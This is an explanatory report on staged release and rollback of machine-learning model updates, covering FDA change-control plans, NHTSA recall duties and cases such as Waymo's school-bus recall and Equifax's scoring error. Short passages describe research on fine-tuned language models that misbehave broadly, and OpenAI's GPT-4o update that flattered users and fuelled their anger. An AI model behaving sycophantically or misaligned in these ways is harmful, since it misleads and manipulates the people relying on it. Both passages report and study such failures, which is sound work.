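# Staged rollout and rollback of AI model updates in medicine, driving and finance

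## Model updates, regressions and the stages of a release

Hospitals use machine-learning models to read scans, lenders use them to score applicants, and a few companies use them to operate driverless cars. The makers of these models keep changing them after release. A *model update* is any change to a deployed model, or to the software around it, that can alter its outputs. In a *staged rollout* the maker gives the update to a growing share of users and watches for harm, and in a *rollback* it returns the deployed systems to an earlier version. Web companies developed both practices largely for ordinary software, where a bad release tends to show up as errors or delays. Failures in a learned model can be harder to notice, because a new version that does better on average may still get wrong what the old one got right. In August 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo changed how its software predicts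 the behaviour of other road users. Some of its cars then drove on past school buses whose red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator.

### What an update can change

The core of a learned model is its weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that turn an input into an output. Training software adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, so retraining on new data changes the model itself.

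Many updates don't change the model's weights. If a program scores scans from 0 to 1 and flags everything above 0.5, raising that threshold to 0.6 will make it flag fewer patients, though every score stays the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, gives other examples in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025. A manufacturer might accept images from another brand of scanner, add the patient's age as an input, rescale the data before they reach the model, or move to a newer operating system or cloud service. The FDA also asks whether every device will get the same change or each hospital will get its own, which matters for testing because local changes produce more than one new version.

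A change to the code around a model can do damage on a large scale. On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the largest US credit-reporting companies, changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. The CFPB (2025), the US consumer-finance regulator, found in its order against the company that some of the inputs, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, then depended on a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring formulas such as FICO's ran on these wrong inputs until 8 April, and a review of the formulas alone would not have found the fault. Equifax later concluded that it had lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by 10 points or more, and those of 139,000 by at least 25.

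### Why a small change can reach far

In conventional software, a programmer can often change one rule without affecting the others. In a neural network, most outputs depend on many of the same weights, so an adjustment that improves the answers to one kind of case also changes the answers to others. Training limits those changes only on the examples it covers.

Test scores do little to constrain how a model behaves on cases unlike the test data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models that score about the same on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The paper calls this underspecification and finds some of it in all but the simplest tasks and models. A retrained model can therefore match the old version's score while relying on different patterns in the data, and then give a different result for an unusual patient.

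The most extreme examples come from language models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small, specialised data set) on insecure computer code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets out two explanations. One is that the narrow data shift an internal representation of the kind of author behind the text, which the model uses everywhere. The other is that the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the weight changes that serve the narrow task also affect other behaviour. The paper identifies a set of internal directions that exist before fine-tuning, and blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut the broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. *Not All Misalignment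 Is Alike* (November 2026) still treats the cause as open. A credit score built on a few dozen inputs has far less room for this sort of spread than a language model, so these percentages should not be applied to it, but the subject of the new training data is still a poor guide to where its behaviour will change.

There is also no dependable way yet to predict which correct answers an update will make wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of openly available language models to find a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify the newly wrong answers. Some signs helped on some tasks, but none was best across all tasks and updates. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen 3, named the howler monkey.

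### Regressions, outages and drift

A *behavioural regression* is a case or class of cases that the old version handled properly and the new version does not. Engineers call a single case a negative flip. Average accuracy can hide regressions. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two hypothetical updates with the same net effect on accuracy. One breaks one case in ten, while the other breaks three in ten but fixes enough others to make up the difference. The second update would be much more disruptive for a hospital that has learned where its software is reliable.

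Crashes and outages are easier to catch than wrong answers. In Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing web services, the preferred metrics for monitoring an example service are response time and the numeric codes a server returns to report success or failure. Neither detects a wrong answer. A program that misses a tumour will usually finish on time and report success, just as Equifax's server went on producing scores for three weeks.

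In *drift*, by contrast, the world changes while the model stays the same. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and health-care infrastructure among its causes. A 2022 paper, *The silent trial*, describes a severe case involving a model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. On stored data the model had an AUC of 0.90, which means that it ranked an infant with the condition above one without it 90% of the time. On new patients the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found shifts in the infants' ages and in which kidney was obstructed, and a change in image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

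Rollback can undo a regression but not drift, because the old version would face the same changed conditions. The boundary between the two is not always clear. In both the Equifax case and the kidney study, the inputs changed while the model did not, but Equifax had changed its own code and so had an earlier version to go back to. Regression and drift can also occur at the same time, which is one reason Google's engineers consider it risky to compare results from before and after a release. They prefer to run both versions over the same period, so that outside changes affect both equally.

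### The stages of a release

The first step, *permission*, determines whether the maker may release a change on its own authority. In US medicine, it often may not. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally expects a new submission when the device changes. The main exception is a predetermined change control plan, in which the agency agrees in advance to specified future changes. US banks have more freedom. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed issued with two other agencies, describes validation before first use as the general practice but sets no enforceable standards.

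The next stage is *comparison on stored data*. The maker runs both versions on the same recorded cases, with known answers, to see where the new one is better or worse. This is inexpensive and harms nobody, but it tests only the kinds of cases in the records. The FDA cautions that retrospective tests of this kind "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

In *shadow mode*, which medical writers also call a silent trial, the new version runs on live inputs while the maker or the hospital records its outputs and nobody acts on them. This tests whether the model performs as well on current cases, in their actual mix and quality, as it did on stored data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends the stage because retrospective data may not capture differences in how staff take images or in how a clinic works. One hospital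 evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, kept the AI's findings from radiologists and reviewed them afterwards. Such a set-up cannot show how a radiologist would have responded to the findings. Practice also varies a good deal, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the medical literature, describes this phase as not yet standardised.

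A *canary release* gives the new version to a small share of users, vehicles or sites and expands only if agreed metrics hold up. The rest stay on the old version and serve as the control group. This is the first stage at which people or machines act on the new version's outputs, so it can show whether anything goes wrong when they do. In Google's example of the benefit, a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic produces an overall failure rate of 1%. Because the fault is hard to see in the overall rate, the operator has to count errors separately for each version.

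*Widening* raises the share in steps. Each step tests whether the result holds at sites and in conditions that the canary group did not include, and puts more people at risk if it does not.

When a fault appears, the aim is to stop the harm as soon as possible, and rollback is one way to do this. Another is to *fix forward*, which means releasing a newer version that repairs the fault. An *operating restriction* keeps the faulty version in service but bars it from the conditions in which it fails. In Google's example of a release that cannot be rolled back, the defect continues to harm users while engineers find it, patch it and deploy again.

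In April 2025 OpenAI took an update of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, through several of these stages and withdrew it within days. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. Tests on stored data generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. None of the tests before launch had specifically measured sycophancy. The small trial relied partly on users' approval, which flattery can raise, so the fault may have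 improved the trial's results.

### How medicine, driving and finance differ

How much each stage can reveal depends on the setting, and four facts account for most of the difference.

| | Medicine | Driving | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon an error becomes visible | Days to years, when a biopsy, a later scan or the course of the illness settles the matter | Seconds for a crash or traffic offence; longer to trace it to an update | Months or years for a bad loan; usually never for a sound applicant whom the lender refused |
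| Who controls the deployed systems | Usually the hospital, running a supplier's software | The operator of a robotaxi fleet; for private cars, owner and maker between them | The lender, often relying on an outside supplier's scores or models |
| Whether a human stands between output and harm | Usually a clinician | Nobody in a driverless car; the driver in an assisted one | Often nobody for routine loans; staff for larger or disputed ones |
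| How rare the worst errors are | Rare in screening, where few patients have the disease | Very rare per mile driven | Less a matter of rarity than of reach: one fault can affect a large group at once |

*Label delay* is the time between a model's output and the moment its correctness becomes known. *Canary Release*, a description of the technique for software engineers, envisages a rollout that finishes in minutes or hours, but a lender that waited for repayments would need months for each step. Medicine and finance therefore have to rely on earlier and less direct evidence, which can still be good. For example, Equifax measured the damage from its coding error by analysing how far scores had moved. This check doesn't require knowing who later defaulted, and a lender or credit bureau can run it within a day.

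Control varies within sectors as well as between them. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles in its recall, so it could update them without asking customers. A bank that buys a model has less control because, as the Federal Reserve points out, the vendor may withhold the code, data and method.

Shadow mode is easy to arrange in medicine because a clinician reads the scan anyway. After release, the clinician can still catch some of the model's errors, but people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions. A driverless car has no human driver to catch its errors. Police and other road users can see them, but the worst errors are so rare that a small test fleet may never make one. In the school-bus case, Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations across its whole fleet and no collisions.

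## Deciding whether a medical model update needs new FDA review

Before releasing an update to a medical AI model in the United States, a company must decide for itself whether the FDA needs to review the change first. Some changes need a new submission, others need only an entry in the company's own records, and others can go out under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has already authorised. If the company wrongly skips a submission, the updated device is legally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction against its sale.

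### Which changes need a submission

The test for whether an update needs new review depends on how the device first reached the market. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called its predicate. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

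For a 510(k) device, federal regulations require a new submission when a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or when there is a major change to its intended use. The same rule applies to later changes to De Novo devices. Because the rule says "could", the maker has to consider what the change might do as well as what its own tests found. The rule also covers improvements, so a retrained model that finds more tumours can need review. For a PMA device, the maker must file a supplement to the original application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is small, with some exceptions.

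A change below these thresholds needs no submission, but the maker still has to review it, approve it and keep a record. For PMA devices, the maker also lists such changes in periodic reports to the FDA.

If the device has an authorised PCCP, the maker checks the plan first. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, reduces this check to whether the plan lists the change and whether the maker used the plan's methods and reached its performance targets. If both are true, the maker documents the change and releases it. Otherwise the maker applies the ordinary thresholds and will usually need a submission, because a plan contains only changes that would have needed one without the plan. Plans are optional, and a maker that has one can still send the FDA a new submission instead.

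### What is law and what is advice

The legal basis for these plans is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added on 29 December 2022. Under this section, a maker does not need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. It covers all devices, with or without software. For De Novo devices, the FDA relies on a different part of the Act, which lets it set special requirements for each new device type.

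Congress requires that a planned change keep the device within its intended use and that a 510(k) device remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. According to FDA slides on the 2022 law, the device must also be safe and effective "without any change", so a maker cannot use a plan to promise a repair that the device already needs. The FDA may also require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

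Section 515C also limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate for later products. When a maker compares a new device with a predicate that has a plan, it must use the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, updates the agency never examined could become the standard for the next product. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

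Most of the detail about what a plan should contain is in FDA guidance, which is not binding. In this guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But a recommendation gains legal force once it enters a plan. A maker that writes a recommended test into its PCCP and then skips it has departed from the authorised plan, and will probably need a new submission before it can release the change. For some devices, the regulations themselves set requirements. For example, the eCFR, the official online code of federal regulations, requires labelling about the PCCP for one type of imaging software.

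The details below come from the guidance's December 2024 text. The FDA's page for the August 2025 reissue describes the same three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August version, reports that it also has a decision flowchart and appendices of example scenarios. The approach had also changed little between the 2023 draft and the December 2024 text. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) compares those two versions and considers the most noteworthy difference to be the broader title, which now covers all AI, not just machine learning. A maker preparing a submission now should work from the August 2025 text.

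### What goes into a plan

A PCCP opens with a *description of modifications*, which lists the specific changes the maker plans and the reason for each. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes that the maker can test. These changes can include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting new kinds of input or equipment, and improving performance for a group of patients for whom the maker previously had too little data. The maker also states how often it expects to update the model and whether a person or the software will carry out each change. The FDA will consider plans for models that keep learning automatically, but suggests that makers limit how much such a model may change.

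The list of modifications in a plan can be fairly broad. Apple has an authorised plan for its Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature 2.0, software that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation in Apple Watch pulse data. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the list in that plan defines "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms.

The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

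- Data management covers how the maker will collect new cases and establish the correct answer for each. It also covers how the maker will keep test cases away from the people and software training the model.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what will trigger the work, such as a certain quantity of new data or evidence of drift.
- Performance evaluation covers the study design, the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, which the maker fixes in advance.
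- Update procedures cover how the new version will reach devices, what the maker will tell users, and how it will watch for trouble afterwards.

The FDA wants makers to state which methods apply to each change on the list, and gives a sample table for doing so. For example, this prevents a maker from testing a new scanner with a method it designed for retraining on more images from the old one.

In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias against some patients. The maker compares the device with each change alone to the unchanged device, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. Changes that are harmless individually can cause a fault when combined, as may have happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

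### Comparing versions, and what happens when a test fails

The FDA recommends that the maker test each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. If the maker compared each version only with its predecessor, a series of small declines could pass and leave the device well below the standard the FDA authorised. The maker still needs the comparison with the predecessor because, after several improvements, a new version could be much worse than the one hospitals are using and still beat the original.

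These are mostly comparisons of totals, such as the share of sick patients that each version identifies. The FDA also suggests looking beyond totals, and its questions for makers cover high-risk groups of patients, difficult cases, and whether a gain in sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the model flags) lowers specificity (the share of healthy patients that it does not flag) too much. But the guidance doesn't recommend counting negative flips, so a plan can follow all of its testing advice and still not show which patients the new version gets wrong.

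If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the plan should commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The maker may run the test again only if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This exception is sensible when, for example, someone loaded the wrong files, but it can be abused. The maker investigates the cause itself, and if it repeats a test often enough, it may eventually pass by luck. An auditor should therefore ask for the failed runs as well as the successful one.

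Test data can also become less reliable when developers reuse the same cases for several updates, because they gradually learn which changes score well on those cases. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse a test set how they will prevent this, but does not limit how many times they may reuse it.

### Staging and rollback in the guidance

The FDA gives much less advice on releasing an update than on testing one. A plan should state whether each update will be global or local. A local update goes to only some sites, as a canary release does, but its purpose is to fit the model to those sites. The guidance has no recommendation to run the new version in shadow mode, to release it to a few hospitals first, or to wait between steps.

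Rollback appears once, in the last of the FDA's suggested questions about monitoring. The agency asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". It may still authorise an update plan that includes neither.

Other questions in the same appendix would be useful to a maker that stages its release anyway. The FDA asks how the maker will track adverse events for different updates, how users will see which version produced a result, and whether they can opt out of an update. Without adverse event tracking and visible version information, hospitals running different versions cannot be compared fairly. The agency also asks whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model and whether it plans to report clinically important differences. This comes closest to a search for negative flips, though the FDA raises it as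 a question about communicating with patients and users, not as a condition of release.

A maker may write a staged release into its protocol, with numeric criteria to meet before each step and a threshold for rollback. It would then have to follow those steps, because skipping one could count as departing from the plan.

In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on the whole life cycle of AI-enabled devices. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, a paper on governing AI in health care, the draft covers monitoring for data drift and responding to safety problems once a device is in use.

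### The patient monitor, inside and outside the plan

The FDA illustrates the rules with an imaginary intensive care device. Its software reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the start of a dangerous instability. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the model still detects enough real episodes.

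The FDA uses letters in place of figures, but suppose the original version catches 90% of episodes and the plan sets a non-inferiority margin of 3 percentage points. The retrained model must then produce significantly fewer false alarms and be shown, after allowing for chance, to catch at least 87% of episodes. If it meets both requirements, the maker updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and releases the new version without a new FDA submission. The FDA measures the margin from the original device, so a later update cannot lose another three points.

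In the scenario outside the plan, the maker retrains the model to catch more episodes. The new version catches no more than the old one and has the same false-alarm rate, but it can predict an episode before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability, which requires a new submission because the plan does not mention prediction or include a method for testing it.

The model in this second scenario may well be the more valuable one, but it falls outside the plan because it comes with a new claim about what the device is for, and the FDA has not reviewed any evidence for that claim. The example does not cover what should happen if the maker releases the same model without advertising the new ability. Nurses might then hear alarms for patients who still look stable and assume the alarms are false. Under the general rule, the maker would have to consider whether that could significantly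 affect safety.

The FDA's other imaginary devices show similar boundaries.

| Device | Inside the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary-care staff | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder, at the sites where this applies | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of correctness from the one in the protocol |
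| Chest X-ray software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes | Finding more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Also looking for a collapsed lung |
| Ultrasound software for the shoulder | Improving both sensitivity and specificity | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children |

The ventilator case is the easiest to overlook. The maker carried out a change listed in the plan but had to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer), and that alone put the update outside the plan. A maker whose data source or expert panel might become unavailable should therefore describe an alternative in the protocol from the start.

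### A real plan and an update made under it

The FDA (2025) cleared one of these plans on 7 November for Fibresolve, software from the Californian company Imvaria that analyses CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The software reports either that a scan suggests IPF or that the result is inconclusive. According to the FDA database, the agency received the application a little over four months before clearing the plan.

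Under the plan, Imvaria may alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add information other than images, such as the patient's age, sex and breathing-test results. For each type of change, the company must compare the new version with the previous one, using the statistical standards of the original clearance. The public summary describes the required performance as at least "non-inferior" but does not give the margin. Its brief impact assessment lists the same risk for all three changes, that the model could lose accuracy or the ability to work in new settings. The listed precautions are also the same for all three, checking the model on the test data and running standard software tests.

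In July 2026, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) gave the missing margin as 10 percentage points. Several of the paper's authors are from Imvaria. The paper describes a second version that combines the original image model with a new network. The new network also uses age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on the original model.

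The researchers ran both versions on 300 stored cases, 83 of them with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so the new version easily passed the non-inferiority test. The paper acknowledges that the improvement could be due to chance. The versions disagreed on 10 cases. Combined with the published percentages, this implies that the new version corrected eight of the old one's errors and made two new ones, which the paper does not discuss.

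Ten points is a wide margin for a model that finds 41% of cases. With a large enough test, a version that found only 32% could pass, although it would identify over a fifth fewer patients than the original. The plan also requires the new version to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, but the paper tests sensitivity against a threshold of 30%, so such a version could pass that test too.

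Another weakness is the test cases, 300 scans from 2005 to 2018 that Imvaria had already used to win its original authorisation. In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA's summary of that decision, reviewers warned that results on these scans might not hold for modern equipment and imaging methods, and they required a further study after release. They also disagreed with the original study's main measures, because judging sensitivity against a panel of experts but specificity against a fixed figure favoured the device. Reusing the scans was a good way to compare the two versions directly, since any difference came from the software and not from the patients, but it could not settle the FDA's doubt about newer scans.

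The paper also describes the plan as part of Fibresolve's original 2024 authorisation, but the FDA's records show that Imvaria added it through a separate 510(k) in 2025. A hospital can check the plan's date and version in the FDA's database when working out whether it covers a particular update.

### How many makers use the plans

Few AI devices have a PCCP, so the great majority still need a new submission for a significant update. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined FDA records for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA's public list included over 1,250 AI-enabled devices in total by July 2025 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

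Timing explains some of this, because the FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 and makers had only draft guidance until December 2024. But Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, so inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle. They conclude that there are barriers nobody has yet identified.

The study also looked at how much of each plan the public can see.

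| Element of the plan | Share of the 43 plans that reported it publicly |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures show only whether an element appears, and a hospital needs to know more than that. For instance, Fibresolve's summary describes how Imvaria will test changes, but not how large a loss the company would accept.

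Of the plans that described how the maker would notify users, 70% included changes to the labelling or instructions, a third notices in the software, 30% direct written messages to users, and 18% release notes. Just over half used more than one method. A radiologist who is used to how a model behaves is unlikely to reread the instructions without a prompt, so a maker that changes only the labelling may leave the people most affected unaware of the update.

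### The arguments for and against

Supporters of PCCPs argue that the plans bring improvements to patients sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from SAGES, a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, repeated reviews could become a bottleneck for software that improves as it gathers data. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that under earlier arrangements an improvement could take years to reach clinical use, and that a direct comparison on known cases is far more efficient than a new clinical study for every revision. Imvaria has an obvious interest in this argument, but the dates support part of it. One review of about four months covered three kinds of change, and the company published results for an update less than nine months later. The update's benefit was small and uncertain, so it is less clear whether patients gained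 much.

The main limitation is that a plan covers only changes the maker anticipated. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. To add a change later, the maker has to amend the plan, which generally requires another submission. Plans therefore suit routine retraining better than emergencies, because the repair a hospital needs most urgently may be for a fault that nobody predicted and may not be in the plan.

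A maker can plan a change to a model without being able to predict its effects. For example, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can list "retrain on new data", but it cannot list the errors that retraining will introduce. The FDA reviews the maker's method for finding those errors before the new model exists, and does not see the results before release. The safety of every update made under the plan therefore depends on the plan's tests, which are weaker if they use a wide acceptance margin or an old set of scans.

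Some in the industry would prefer less review. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on medical images, from 510(k) review. The paper interprets the denial as a sign that the agency still prefers to manage changes after release through PCCPs.

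### Software outside FDA review, and the European rule

These routes apply only to software that the law treats as a medical device. Section 520(o) of the Act excludes several kinds of software, including some decision support for clinicians. The decision-support exclusion broadly covers software that shows professionals the basis for its recommendations so that they can judge them independently. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Hospitals also build models for their own patients, and many of these never go through FDA review. In such cases no outside body sets acceptance criteria for an update or checks that the update meets them, so the hospital has to do both. It can borrow the structure of a PCCP by writing down the permitted changes, the tests and the largest acceptable loss in performance before it starts retraining.

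The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. As adopted in 2024, it requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before sale, and a new one whenever the provider substantially modifies the system. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Medical AI also falls under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, which requires the makers of many devices to get approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, for changes that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act's exemption does not by itself remove that requirement, so a maker with an authorised PCCP in the United States may still need approval for the same update in Europe.

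## What vehicle regulators require of a driving software update

Companies can release new driving software on American roads without federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, makers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency acts mainly after release, when crashes or complaints point to a fault. A car maker has to determine whether a change it has already released created a safety defect, while a medical device maker has to determine before release whether a change needs FDA review. European and Chinese regulators check more in advance, but their update rules deal mostly with how new software is managed and installed, and much less with whether it drives worse than the old software.

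### What a US maker must do before release

The federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and mirrors, but none sets how well an automated driving system must drive. According to an entry in the federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, there is "no uniform approach" to assessing the safety of vehicles with these systems.

An update can still violate an existing standard. In early 2024 Tesla recalled about 2.2 million cars because the lettering on some brake warning lights was smaller than the rules allow, and fixed it with a remote update. The Safety Act, the 1966 law behind NHTSA's powers, also prohibits manufacturers from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires. These rules cover particular features of the car and do little to restrict changes in how its software predicts traffic.

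No federal rule requires a manufacturer to run a driving update in shadow mode, release it in stages or keep the earlier version ready to restore. Manufacturers also do not have to notify NHTSA before releasing a routine update.

NHTSA has more say in advance when a company needs an exemption from the standards. In the summer of 2026 it let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, put up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels or pedals into commercial service each year for two years. *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, from NHTSA, describes the oversight as "enhanced" and "adaptable". The agency can also attach conditions to an exemption. The cap limits how many vehicles Zoox can deploy, but it does not replace a canary release, because one update could still reach all of them on the same night.

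### Crash reports

NHTSA gets early warning mainly from an order that makes companies report crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed together but need a human driver to supervise them throughout. The order applies if the system was in use at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

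| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
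| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even if its only source is a news story or an unverified complaint. A company that reports late or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimated that it would receive about 9,100 initial reports a year from some 110 companies. It also decided to keep the order unchanged for now and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

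The reports are a poor way to find behavioural regressions. Under the order, a crash must involve a physical impact, so a car that runs a red light and hits nothing generates no report. Waymo's school-bus citations, which involved no collisions, would not have qualified. Several commenters wanted the order to cover more, but NHTSA replied that reporting near misses would add to the industry's burden.

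The order doesn't collect mileage either. Suppose an operator doubles its fleet in the month it releases a new version, and its crash reports double too. The new version may drive as well as the old one, or it may drive worse while the added cars work shorter hours, and the reports alone aren't enough to tell which. NHTSA accepts this limit. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare technologies, and it can demand mileage once it opens an investigation.

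NHTSA's crash report form has a field for the version of the automation feature, but a company may claim that the version, its account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for are confidential. If NHTSA accepts the claim for the version, outside researchers can't tell which public reports are from before an update and which are from after it.

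### From a suspected defect to a recall

A maker must recall a vehicle if it fails a federal standard or has a safety-related defect. NHTSA counts the software of a driving system as motor vehicle equipment, so the same duty applies to it. The law's definition of a defect includes a defect in performance, so software that works just as its engineers intended can still be defective if it creates an unreasonable risk of an accident.

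The duty to notify NHTSA begins when a manufacturer learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety. A federal court held in a 1983 case against General Motors that the duty also begins when a manufacturer *should* have decided this, so a company can't delay a recall by leaving its investigation open. In most recalls, the manufacturer makes this decision itself, sometimes under pressure from the agency.

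NHTSA can also investigate. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the maker for records, and moves to a more detailed engineering analysis if the concern still seems justified. It may then ask for a recall. If the maker refuses, the agency can order a recall after hearing the maker's case and reaching a formal decision. The maker can contest the order in court.

An investigation can begin without a crash. In September 2026, the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, published a national strategy for automated vehicles. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that, under this strategy, an automated vehicle's traffic violation may also be evidence of a safety defect. NHTSA took a similar view in July, when it wrote to developers about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. The law firm Holland & Knight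 (2026) reports that the agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case.

Once a maker has decided that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to file a report under Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations. The report must contain:

- the vehicles affected, how the maker identified them, and how they differ from similar vehicles that it left out
- how many there are, and what percentage the maker thinks actually have the defect
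- a description of the defect and of the risk it creates
- a chronology of the main events behind the decision, including relevant complaints, field reports and warranty claims
- the remedy, and the schedule for providing it

If the maker doesn't have some of this information yet, it files what it has and adds the rest later. It must also notify owners (normally within 60 days), fix the vehicles for free, and regularly report to NHTSA how many it has fixed.

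The chronology is the most useful part for judging how well a company ran a release, because it shows how long the company took to connect reports from the road with a particular version. The rule does not require the company to report which tests the version passed before release, or whether some vehicles received it before others, though a company may volunteer these facts.

### Why a remote fix is still a recall

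A vehicle recall legally requires notice and a free remedy, whether the remedy is a workshop repair or a remote software update. In September 2021, Tesla sent out an update to help its driver-assistance software detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA asked why in October, and wrote that a manufacturer must file one whenever a remote update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

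A maker that removes a safety defect by rolling back to the old version has still remedied a defect, so it must report the defect, as Tesla did later in 2021 after withdrawing a beta version of its driving software.

Unlike a quiet repair, filing with NHTSA puts the fault on the public record and lets the agency check that the fix reached every vehicle and worked, even when every car already has it. The main gap is that the manufacturer judges the risk first. If it finds a regression, corrects it within a day and concludes that the fault never posed an unreasonable risk, it files nothing, and the public may never learn that the new version was worse.

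### Federal proposals in 2026

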